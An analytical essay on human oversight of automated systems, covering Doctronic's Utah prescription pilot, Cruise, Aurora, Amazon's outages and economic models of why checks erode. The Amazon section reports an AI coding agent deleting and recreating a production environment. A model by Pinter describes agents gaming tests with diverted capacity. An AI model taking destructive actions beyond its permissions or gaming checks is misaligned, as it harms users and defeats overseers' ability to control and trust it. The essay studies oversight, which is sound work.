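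Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lists 192 drugs. They include common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances. The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases:

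| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase one the software is advisory in effect. In phase two patients no longer wait for a doctor, but doctors still review just as many decisions. Most of the saving in doctors' time comes in phase three.

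The company has a strong financial reason to have doctors review only 5–10% of renewals. It charges $4 per renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If a doctor's time costs $120 an hour (an invented figure), a two-minute review costs as much as the whole fee. Reviewing 5–10% of renewals would bring the average down to 20 to 40 cents per renewal.

Two hundred and fifty patients are not many for 192 drugs. Even if doctors found no harmful decisions among them, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. The FDA wanted evidence from 7,430 patients before it would consider removing the anaesthetist, although over-sedation is a more immediate danger than most mistaken renewals.

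*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the threshold as 250 patients, as the agreement does, but Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) and Dinsmore report 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The agreement lists nine classes, so a per-class threshold would require 2,250 reviews if the company uses the same classes. It would also be a better test, because 250 correct renewals of allergy tablets are little evidence that the AI would renew blood thinners correctly.

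### Early results and extra checks

Results published in May showed that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two thought renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

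The 97% agreement figure is flattering because a second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had not agreed, which could raise the rate but not lower it. The reviewers also worked with Doctronic. Still, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to its medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, and that an independent evaluation had begun.

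The software seems to err towards caution. Doctors thought 31% of the cases it referred to them for clinical reasons were unnecessary referrals. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its software and the doctors disagreed, and rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

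In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement too late to comment before the launch. Eleven of its 14 members called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. State officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the grounds that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, the same check that cost Doctronic its fee.

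The criticism led to more checks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the pilot. Patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots would have to answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, see a doctor after about 90 days and then have a doctor's review twice a year. The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service saying it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

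The office rejected a stricter proposal to require access to each patient's full health record or a free video appointment. It recommended that Doctronic offer both but let patients decline. It argued that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memo, the office proposed a blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list, which suggests the original selection was less cautious than the office had believed.

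In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. But seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in phase one.

### Checks that expire

The FDA specified in writing what result would end its requirement for an on-site anaesthetist. Utah's agreement specifies how many patients doctors must review and what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but not what level of agreement is good enough. State officials told the medical board that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two, which leaves the decision to the officials' judgement. Under the decision-support exemption, a doctor has to keep making the decision however accurate the software becomes, unless the company gives up the exemption.

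A company facing an open-ended check can put up with it, lobby against it or let it become a formality. If the regulator has said what evidence would end the check, the company has a reason to measure how well its system performs while people are still checking it. Tesla's public case for its robotaxis lacked this kind of evidence.

This arrangement is weak because the company collecting the evidence usually wants the check to end, and it may change the product after the test. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. Such a change may be sensible, but doctors will have reviewed the more cautious version, and under the agreement the count of 250 patients does not restart when the software changes.

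The agreement is also much clearer about relaxing review than about restoring it. The software has to refer a patient to a doctor if the case is too complex, the information conflicts or the patient may be having complications from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. But these rules apply to individual cases, and no error rate or injury would automatically return the whole system to phase one. The state would have to decide to change or end the agreement, which it can do at any time.

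## Checks restored after failures: Cruise, Aurora and Amazon

Utah has not had to restore a check on Doctronic, because doctors still review every renewal. Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), and the truck company Aurora had both begun driverless services when outsiders pressed them to put people back in the driver's seat. California's regulator pressed Cruise in October 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. PACCAR, which made Aurora's trucks, pressed Aurora in May 2025, though Aurora mentioned no crash when it announced the change. In March 2026, Amazon reportedly slowed changes to its most important retail software after a run of outages. Each check came within about three weeks of the crash, launch or outage that led to it.

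### Cruise loses its driverless permits

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car dragged her, and she suffered serious injuries. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) immediately suspended Cruise's permits to offer driverless rides and to test driverless cars. According to the agency's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), it can do this when it finds an "unreasonable risk to public safety", and a suspension has no set length.

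Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023) reports that Cruise could still run its cars with a safety driver, and that the DMV told the company what it would have to do to get its permits back. In effect, 22 days after the crash, the regulator had restored constant human supervision in each car.

A safety driver might not have avoided the collision, since the woman came into the car's path so suddenly. But a driver who knew that the car had hit someone would presumably have stopped and got out. A remote assistant is a poor substitute here, because the car must first detect the problem and request help.

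The DMV also objected to what Cruise had told it. According to Motor Authority, the agency's reasons included that the cars were "not safe for the public's operation" and that Cruise had "misrepresented" safety information. KQED reports that Cruise had not disclosed the full details of the collision. Cruise later agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about the crash, according to a headline carried with AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024).

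These are separate problems. A company can correct dangerous driving by changing the software and showing the regulator that the new version works. But if the regulator cannot trust the company's account of a crash, it has little reason to trust the company's evidence about the repair. A safety driver gives the public some protection in the meantime, whether or not the company's reports are accurate.

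It is hard to know whether the DMV would have suspended the permits for the crash alone. The 22-day gap could mean the agency acted only when it learned what Cruise had left out, but investigations also take time. Waymo kept its driverless service after one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, so a collision does not automatically end driverless operation. But that car had braked and her injuries were minor, which makes it a much easier case for a regulator.

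### Why GM gave up on robotaxis

With a paid safety driver in every car, Cruise could test its robotaxis but could not build a profitable business on them.

For more than a year after Cruise paused its robotaxi service, GM's executives kept saying that it would soon be back (Mathews, 2024). On 10 December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxis. According to WBHM's *GM to retreat from robotaxis*, the company cited the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand the business and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market".

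Cruise was expensive long before the crash. GM had spent nearly $10 billion on it since 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*, and Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* notes that it did not make money. Spread evenly, GM's spending was about $1.2 billion a year, so the $500,000 fine equalled roughly four hours of it. The time lost to the suspension must have cost far more than the fine. Cruise's driverless cars were off the road while Waymo's kept carrying passengers, so the suspension probably contributed to the competition that GM later complained about.

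The crash and Cruise's poor disclosure therefore explain why the safety driver came back, but cost better explains why the business ended. If the suspension alone had been enough to end it, GM could have closed Cruise in 2023 and saved a year's expense. But a company with a cheaper robotaxi programme might have waited longer for its permits, and the wait might have been shorter if it had told the DMV everything.

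GM moved Cruise's engineers into a joint team working on driver assistance. Its main driver-assistance product is Super Cruise, which GM (2024) describes as "hands-off, eyes-on". By then the company offered it on more than 20 models, and customers were driving over 10 million miles a month with it. Super Cruise customers supervise their own cars unpaid, whereas Cruise had to pay its safety drivers. Mercedes similarly replaced its Level 3 system with a supervised one.

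The DMV never relaxed its check on Cruise, because GM closed the robotaxi business before the driverless service resumed. But GM intends to relax the requirement that its own customers watch the road, starting with the eyes-off system planned for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ.

### An observer in Aurora's driver's seat

Aurora's change was milder, and the company insisted it was unnecessary. On 1 May 2025 it announced a regular driverless freight service between Dallas and Houston, with Uber Freight and the carrier Hirschbach Motor Lines as partners. Fifteen days later its chief executive, Chris Urmson, announced that a person would sit behind the wheel. Urmson (2025), in *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, wrote that PACCAR had asked for this because of "certain prototype parts" in its trucks.

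An Aurora observer who had already been riding in the back on some trips now moved to the front. Urmson wrote that the observer "will not operate the vehicle", and that Aurora's software would still do all the driving, including pulling over in an emergency. Yet Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reports that the observer could intervene if needed.

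Both descriptions can be true, because somebody in the driver's seat can reach the brake even if the job is to leave it alone. The value of the check depends on whether the observer has to watch the road and when they may take over, and Urmson did not explain either in his announcement. An observer who is merely present might help after a breakdown but could easily miss the seconds in which a part fails. The title of Heavy Duty Trucking's *Why Aurora Put Drivers Back Behind the Wheel of Its Autonomous Trucks* (2025) overstates the change, since Aurora did not give the driving back to people.

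Urmson said the company was confident that the observer was "not required to operate the truck safely". He cited 2.7 million tests covering nearly 10,000 requirements, and more than 6,000 driverless miles on the route.

The 6,000 miles are very weak evidence, equal to about 25 one-way trips on the 240-mile route. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and at that rate an average driver would have a 98% chance of covering 6,000 miles without one. Highway driving usually has fewer crashes per mile, which would make a clean record even less informative. The tests are more persuasive, but outsiders cannot judge their coverage of PACCAR's prototype parts, and PACCAR probably knew more about those parts than Aurora did.

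PACCAR also had different incentives. Aurora and the freight companies would get much of the benefit of an empty cab, while PACCAR would share the embarrassment, and perhaps the legal trouble, if one of its trucks crashed. PACCAR could not suspend a permit, but Aurora needed trucks and described PACCAR as a long-time partner. That was enough to put a person back in the cab less than three weeks after the launch, without a regulator's intervention or a public dispute.

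### What the observer cost

The observer used up the labour that a driverless truck is supposed to save, but Aurora had so few trucks that the extra wages were small for a company trying to persuade a truck maker to work with it. The trucks had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026). Observing every one of those miles at 60 mph would have taken about 7,300 hours, which four full-time employees could cover in a year.

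Observers would be very expensive for Aurora's customers. Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 trucks equipped with Aurora's system. If each ran for 20 hours a day, observers would have to spend 10,000 hours in them every day. Hirschbach would need 1,250 people on eight-hour shifts, before allowing for days off. It would also lose some of the benefit of a truck that does not need to rest. Fung (2026), in *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler*, notes that human drivers have to stop after 11 hours. Aurora could therefore accept observers as a temporary measure, but it could hardly sell hundreds of trucks that each needed one.

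### Do the trucks run without one now?

They probably do, at least in part of the fleet. In July 2026 Aurora launched a second generation of driverless trucks. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that the engineering company Roush aims to build them at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026. The new trucks appear to be based on the International LT, which PACCAR does not make, so PACCAR's request would not apply to them.

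In October Fung described Aurora's trucks on the Dallas–Houston highway as having no driver. They let other vehicles merge, and they change lanes to make room for a truck on the shoulder, but they cannot honk on their own. Fung's description is good evidence that nobody is driving, but not quite proof that the cab is empty, because Aurora also called its trucks driverless in 2025, when an observer sat in some of them.

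If the new trucks do run with no one on board, Aurora will have kept an observer in the driver's seat for a little over a year. It will have removed that check by changing trucks, without PACCAR having to agree that PACCAR trucks were safe enough.

### Amazon's December outage

Amazon restored a check without being forced to by anyone outside the company, and it disputes much of what journalists have reported. The first outage, in mid-December 2025, was small. A tool that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing arm, use to track their costs stopped working for 13 hours. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

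Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The outage affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. The Financial Times also reported a second AWS incident linked to AI tools. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS entirely false, but the newspaper also reports a narrower reply from the company, that the incident did not affect a customer-facing service.

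The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. A tool with too much access can do great damage, whoever granted that access, but the mistake would not have been exposed if the tool had never decided to delete anything. Amazon's explanation is more useful for prevention, because tighter permissions would have stopped Kiro automatically, without anyone having to judge whether its plan was sensible.

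Amazon added several safeguards, including mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live production systems. The peer review requirement is the clearest example of a human check Amazon introduced after an incident involving an AI agent, because the company announced it itself.

### Lost orders and a disputed cause

The outages of March 2026 were much more serious. On 2 March Amazon's retail site gave customers the wrong delivery times, which reportedly caused 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. On 5 March the site and app went down for nearly six hours, and Amazon reportedly lost another 6.3 million orders. These figures come from Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

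On 10 March, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, devoted a weekly technology meeting to the outages. According to the Financial Times, a briefing note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also said that safeguards for new uses of generative AI were "not yet fully established". Junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change.

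Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions. The deletion may have been an attempt to protect tools that Amazon was pressing its engineers to use, or an ordinary correction to an inaccurate draft.

In its public reply, Amazon said only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have.

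If Amazon's account is correct, the AI tool only gave advice, and an engineer who could have ignored it carried out the harmful step. "Unrelated" is still hard to accept, since the engineer was following the tool's advice. The Financial Times described an agent with too much freedom in December, and Amazon described an advisory tool whose output nobody checked well enough in March. Requiring a person to act on the output would have helped only in the December case.

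Job cuts may also have contributed to the failures. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to deal with each day. Amazon, which cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January, disputes the connection. If the engineers were right, requiring more approval from senior staff would have added to the workload that was causing the failures.

### Ninety days of extra approvals

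Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. But internal documents reported by several outlets describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 retail systems, including those that handle orders and payments. Engineers had to get additional approvals for critical changes, document them and pass automated reliability checks. Treadwell called this "controlled friction".

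Amazon's denial and the reported reset can both be accurate. The reset covered important changes to important systems, whether a person or AI had written the code, while Amazon denied having a rule specifically about AI. The briefing note's stricter rule may have been a proposal that managers dropped or folded into the reset. So it is reasonable to accept that Amazon added human approvals, but not that it required senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change.

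Limiting the approvals to 335 systems made them easier to justify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Amazon loses $2 of profit on each lost order and that an approval takes 15 minutes of a senior engineer's time at $150 an hour. The two March outages would then have cost about $12.8 million, enough to pay for 340,000 approvals, or 11 a day for each system over 90 days. If the approvals had a one-in-ten chance of preventing a repeat, the break-even number would fall to about one a day for each system.

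The break-even point could be lower still, because some customers presumably ordered later and waiting for approval may delay a useful repair. But a senior engineer is more likely than a stranger reading a permission prompt to know that a wiki page is out of date. Like the second technician who could have caught Knight Capital's installation error, the engineer would review a few changes with very large effects.

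If the worst problem was that one team's error spread too far, as Amazon's own diagnosis suggests, another, cheaper protection would be software that releases a change to a small share of customers first and stops if errors rise. This would limit the damage without relying on a reviewer to notice the mistake.

### Whether Amazon kept them

If the 90 days began around the meeting of 10 March, they ended in early June. Amazon does not seem to have said publicly whether it then dropped, extended or replaced the extra approvals, so the reset is weak evidence that a restored check lasts. But it shows that managers at a company committed to AI tools were willing to slow work on their most important systems, at least for a time.

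Pressure to produce more code continued throughout. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026) summarises an internal document that Business Insider had obtained by late April. The retail division wanted 80% of its engineering teams to adopt "AI-native" practices, up from about 60% in February, and expected at least 25 teams to increase their output tenfold this year. Unless those teams made each change larger, they would need many more reviews. If a team made ten times as many changes and each still took a senior engineer 15 minutes to review, one hour of review work a day would grow to ten hours.

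In June Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued against relying on this kind of review. He said that having a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard", because people who make the same decision repeatedly stop paying attention. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that Google, Microsoft and IBM agreed. Brandwine was not discussing the retail reset, but his objection would apply to it if approvals became frequent enough.

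By October Amazon's engineering leaders were less enthusiastic about counting output. In a memo published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), they called measures such as the number of code changes "deeply flawed" and preferred to judge engineers by long-term outcomes. They still urged engineers to bring AI into their daily work as soon as possible. Waiting for approvals reduces the number of changes a team can make, but a team judged by outcomes has more reason to accept the delay because it also has to answer for outages.

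The peer review that followed the December outage may last longer than the retail reset. Amazon announced no end date for it, and it applies when somebody needs access to a live system, so a second person does not necessarily have to approve every change an agent makes there.

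## Why checks erode in some cases and hold in others

Amazon's managers reportedly slowed down their engineers, while many Claude Code users made an effort to avoid delays. The table compares these cases with the others.

| Case | Kind of check | Who pays for it | Who bears the harm | Does skipping it give an advantage? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes's Level 3 cars | Handover | Carmaker, through backup hardware | Driver, other road users | Yes: a Level 2 car needs less hardware | Mercedes replaced it with standing attention |
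| Tesla's supervised cars | Standing attention | Driver | Driver, other road users | Yes: customers want to use their phones | Tesla still requires it, but some drivers ignore it |
| Waymo's robotaxis | Standing attention from an employee | Company | Passengers, other road users | Yes: lower wages | Waymo removed it; cars ask remote staff for advice |
| Tesla's robotaxis | Standing attention from an employee | Company | Passengers, other road users | Yes: lower wages | Tesla removed it but kept remote operators |
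| Algorithmic trading | Automatic limits | Brokers | Brokers, other investors | Yes, until the SEC required limits of every broker | Still required, though Citigroup loosened some of its own |
| Coding agents | Per-action approval | User | User, employer, customers | Yes: faster work | Many users avoided it; Anthropic made automated review the default |
| Sedasys | Anaesthetist on site | Hospital or clinic | Patient | Yes: lower staff costs | The FDA made it a condition of approval and named two studies that could lift it |
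| Decision-support software | Doctor makes each decision | Doctor | Patient | No: keeping the doctor can avoid FDA review | Kept |
| Doctronic | Doctor reviews each renewal | Company | Patient | Yes: the review can cost as much as the fee | Still in place seven months after launch |
| Cruise's robotaxis | Standing attention from an employee | Company | Passengers, other road users | Yes: lower wages | California restored it; GM later closed the service |
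| Aurora's trucks | Observer in the driver's seat | Company | Other road users | Yes: lower wages | Restored at PACCAR's request, then probably dropped with new trucks |
| Amazon's retail software | Extra approvals for critical changes | Amazon | Amazon, customers | Yes: faster releases | Reportedly added for 90 days; Amazon has not said what followed |

In eleven of the twelve cases, somebody would gain by skipping the check, yet some of these checks eroded and others held. The incentive to skip a check is therefore not enough to explain whether it erodes.

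### The cost of waiting for a person

The simplest argument that checks erode is about speed. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016 by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, responds to a proposal to make AI safe by limiting it to giving advice. Gwern argues that advisory systems would lose out to agents, partly because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the slowest part takes up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the overall speed.

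Suppose a coding agent works for ten minutes on a task and its user spends another ten approving its actions. Removing the user would halve the total time. If a new model then does the agent's part in one minute, removing the user would cut the total from 11 minutes to one. The approvals take no longer than before, but their share of the total time has risen from half to about 91%.

Gwern also expects people to lose the skill they need to check the machine, until they introduce more errors than they correct. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to the essay, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square. Gwern also argues that agents will become more intelligent than advisory systems, because they can choose which data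 to gather and how to use their computing time. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

Gwern's argument explains trading and coding agents well, because in both a person's approval delays the work. It explains supervised cars less well. A driver who watches the road doesn't make the trip longer, and the carmaker doesn't pay for the driver's time. Mercedes could therefore move from handovers to constant supervision, the opposite of what the argument predicts. The argument also fits decision-support software poorly, since American law makes the advisory version easier to sell.

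Gwern treats Knight Capital's loss as a natural result of this pressure, since no high-speed trading firm could stay profitable with many people involved in its decisions. But a second technician could have caught Knight's installation error without delaying any trades. Amdahl's law is a reason to remove people from the fast part of a process, but it doesn't justify removing them from the slow decisions that set it up.

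### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a broader economic argument. They call the arrangement that keeps a human in the loop "dynamically unstable", because the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of checking the result depends on scarce human time and experience. They write the cost of checking as:

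Cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is the expert's wage, t is how long it takes for the true outcome to become known, and S is the expert's stock of experience. A compiler reveals some programming errors in milliseconds, so t is tiny. A bad investment may take years to become apparent, and the person who approved it is responsible for it throughout. More experience lowers the cost because an expert can anticipate the outcome.

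A company automates a task when doing so costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to check the result when checking costs less than its verification budget, B, the most it is willing to pay for safety on that task. Catalini and colleagues call tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to check the "safe industrial zone". If a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, it falls into the "runaway risk zone", where a company may deploy the agent anyway and leave other people to bear part of the risk.

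Growing computing power moves more tasks into one of these two zones. What makes the arrangement unstable is that automation also reduces experience. People learn to judge work by doing it, so when agents take over routine tasks, fewer juniors become experts. In the simplified version of the model, experience settles at:

S = (hours of real practice + hours of simulated practice) / d

where d is the rate at which skills fade. With no simulated practice, halving the hours of real practice eventually halves S and doubles the cost of checking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check costs $60 and the company's budget for it is $100. After experience halves, the check costs $120, and the company stops doing it, although the agent is no safer than before.

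The experts who remain speed this up, because their corrections become training data for the next system. Catalini and colleagues do not think collapse is inevitable. Simulated practice can replace some of the lost experience, better monitoring tools can reveal mistakes sooner, and liability can raise the budget.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. Catalini and colleagues assume that automation reduces human practice, though they cite evidence that demand for entry-level workers is falling in jobs exposed to AI. The simplified model also holds wages and the budget fixed. It describes a possible outcome, but they do not estimate how quickly experience disappears.

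A shortage of experts probably doesn't explain approval fatigue with coding agents, because the fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch, long before a shortage of junior programmers could have produced a shortage of experts. Waymo's removal of its safety drivers is also hard to describe as a retreat from verification. Crashes are immediately obvious, and the injury rate over 271 million miles is a good check on the car even though nobody was watching from the driver's seat.

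Amazon is a better example. Its briefing note reportedly proposed that senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. This works only as long as there are enough senior engineers, and juniors who accept an agent's code may learn less than earlier juniors did by writing their own. Any resulting shortage of senior engineers would not have appeared during a 90-day reset but could appear within ten years.

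### Drift that nobody decides on

Nobody at Citigroup decided to have weak controls. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) explained how such weakness can develop from decisions that are each reasonable. He pictured an organisation moving within three boundaries, beyond which it goes bankrupt, its workload becomes unacceptable, or its work is no longer safe. Managers push away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and staff push away from overwork by looking for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures tend to move the organisation towards the safety boundary, while safety campaigns push it back.

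Checks also erode through everyday variation in how people work. People try small changes, keep those that save effort, and usually suffer no harm. Rasmussen thought that written rules were a poor defence because people practically never follow them to the letter. He pointed out that when civil servants want to strike, they "work according to rules".

Separate departments may also weaken different defences without knowing it. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium. The people responsible for its design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each tried to cut costs, and none could see how their decisions combined. Citigroup's order router lost its controls in a similar way, some by decision and others through a software bug.

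*Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned Rasmussen’s description into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift. This shows that his explanation is coherent, but because the simulation was built from his assumptions, it cannot show how often real organisations behave this way.

Drift describes Citigroup's price threshold well, because staff raised it during the pandemic and did not review it for more than two years. It also describes users who approve one more type of command each time a prompt annoys them. It fits Waymo poorly, because the company removes its specialists city by city in planned, public steps. If the software improves enough, the safety boundary can also move, letting a company drop a check without getting closer to an accident. An observer who looks only at the missing check might mistake this for drift.

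### How overseeing can weaken the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that checks also erode because "oversight degrades the overseer": people who rely on an automated system get less practice at the task, lose track of what the system is doing and come to trust it too much. Bainbridge made much the same argument about plant operators in 1983. The possibility that AI training makes the problem worse is new.

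Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how often users approve of what they do. A tired user may approve a plan because it is well written, even if an alert user might have questioned it. If developers count such approvals as success, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users are then less likely to look closely, which produces more careless approvals to train on.

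Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential loop. There is fairly good evidence that people rely too much on automated advice and that users prefer agreeable systems, but much less that careless approvals have already made agents harder to oversee. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, before the prompts could have tired them, so the loop also cannot explain most of what they missed.

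The same paper lists ways to interrupt the loop. Employers can rotate reviewers, enforce breaks and make sure reviewers don't benefit from approving the work. Software can prompt reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's. It can also plant known errors and count how many they catch.

Testing reviewers with planted errors would take little time. If a reviewer answers 100 prompts a day at 30 seconds each, and two of them are planted, the planted prompts take one minute a day. After 20 working days the employer has 40 results, enough to tell a reviewer who catches half of all errors from one who catches 14%. The employer could then improve or remove a check that catches almost nothing. But Mitchell and colleagues caution that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

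The loop has little bearing on trading limits, since software can reject an oversized order without anyone staying alert. It also doesn't explain why Doctronic's doctors still review every renewal. Even if their attention has declined, the company cannot stop reviewing renewals just because the reviews have become less useful.

### Why a company might keep a check

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about control. They argue that a poorly controlled AI system makes too many mistakes to be good business, and that how fast institutions adapt limits how fast companies can deploy AI where mistakes have serious consequences. On this view, a company that removes a useful check too early will lose customers, partners or its licence.

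The clearest evidence for this is Cruise, which lost its permits after the crash and never carried passengers without a driver again, while Waymo continued to expand. Aurora put an observer back in the cab because it needed PACCAR's trucks, though no regulator had ordered it to.

Naked access in stock trading fits much worse. It spread rapidly before the SEC banned it, and MF Global's loss in 2008 did not stop it. Skipping the checks was good business for a broker until one of its customers went bankrupt. Coding agents also spread faster than institutions could adapt. Users could turn off every prompt without asking a regulator, and often without asking their employer.

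Whether poor control loses a company money depends on who pays for the harm. In the earlier example, a 50-cent approval was worthwhile if the average loss from a harmful action exceeded $1,000. If the company bears only a tenth of the loss, the approval is worthwhile to it only if the average loss exceeds $10,000. More generally, in the model by Catalini and colleagues, companies buy too little verification whenever they bear only part of the damage, because they also ignore what their checking teaches others about making agents safe.

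Liability can correct this by making the company pay for more of the harm. Catalini and colleagues expect it to lead AI companies to sell guaranteed, insured results instead of agents, and to compete on how cheaply they can take on the risk. An insurer that had to pay for an agent's mistakes would have good reason to demand checks that catch them, and to charge less where they do. This is a prediction, and none of the histories in the table shows an insurer imposing or removing a check.

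Liability can also preserve the wrong check, as when it gives a carmaker a reason to keep relying on an inattentive driver.

### What a legal mandate can hold in place

When the law requires a check, a company cannot drop it even if doing so would be profitable. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the people responsible must be able to monitor for anomalies, interpret the output, intervene, and override or disregard the system, and they must stay alert to automation bias. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each action, so a company could comply by combining monitoring with an effective way to stop the system.

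The table supports the idea that outside enforcement matters. The user of a coding agent has to spend time on each approval and can usually switch approvals off. A clinic using Sedasys could not waive the requirement for an anaesthetist, a broker cannot legally trade without limits, and Cruise could not reinstate its own driverless permits. In these three cases, somebody who did not bear the burden of the check had the power to keep it.

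But a mandate that keeps a person present may not keep them attentive. The drivers filmed asleep in moving Teslas had a clear duty to watch the road. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar complaint about governance rules, which list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision. Automatic limits avoid this problem because a regulator can test whether software blocks an order that is too large, which is much easier than testing whether a doctor thought about a recommendation before accepting it.

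### Do companies buy enough verification?

Prices may also restrain a badly behaved agent, according to a model by Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. Each company in the model gives an AI agent some computing capacity. The agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without writing software that does what the company needs. It chooses the amount to divert, b, that maximises:

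m × profit + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

The first part of the agent's objective is the profit the company expects to keep. The second is the reward from the unauthorised task, where ψ is the weight the agent gives that task and b₀ sets how quickly the reward levels off.

When agents throughout the economy divert more capacity, companies hire fewer people to work alongside them and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. Pinter calls this price discipline. It can fail if diversion also makes a shared disaster more likely, such as the failure of a service that many companies use. The disaster would destroy part of the companies' profits but not the agents' reward for passing tests, so a higher risk of disaster makes useful work less attractive to the agents. This can produce two stable outcomes, one with little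 diversion and one with a lot.

In an extension, companies can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which lowers ψ. Pinter finds that without a shared risk, companies buy slightly too much verification if their AI capacity stays fixed. Each company assumes that wages will not change, but when all of them verify more, useful production grows and wages rise, so each gains less than it expected. This happens even though verification by one company also protects the others, which might be expected to make companies buy too little.

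With a shared risk, verification also makes a disaster less likely for everyone, a benefit that no single company takes into account. This may or may not outweigh the effect on wages, so companies could be buying too much or too little. The model shows more firmly that, with a shared risk, moving a small amount of spending from AI capacity to verification makes people better off, because agents divert less and useful output does not fall.

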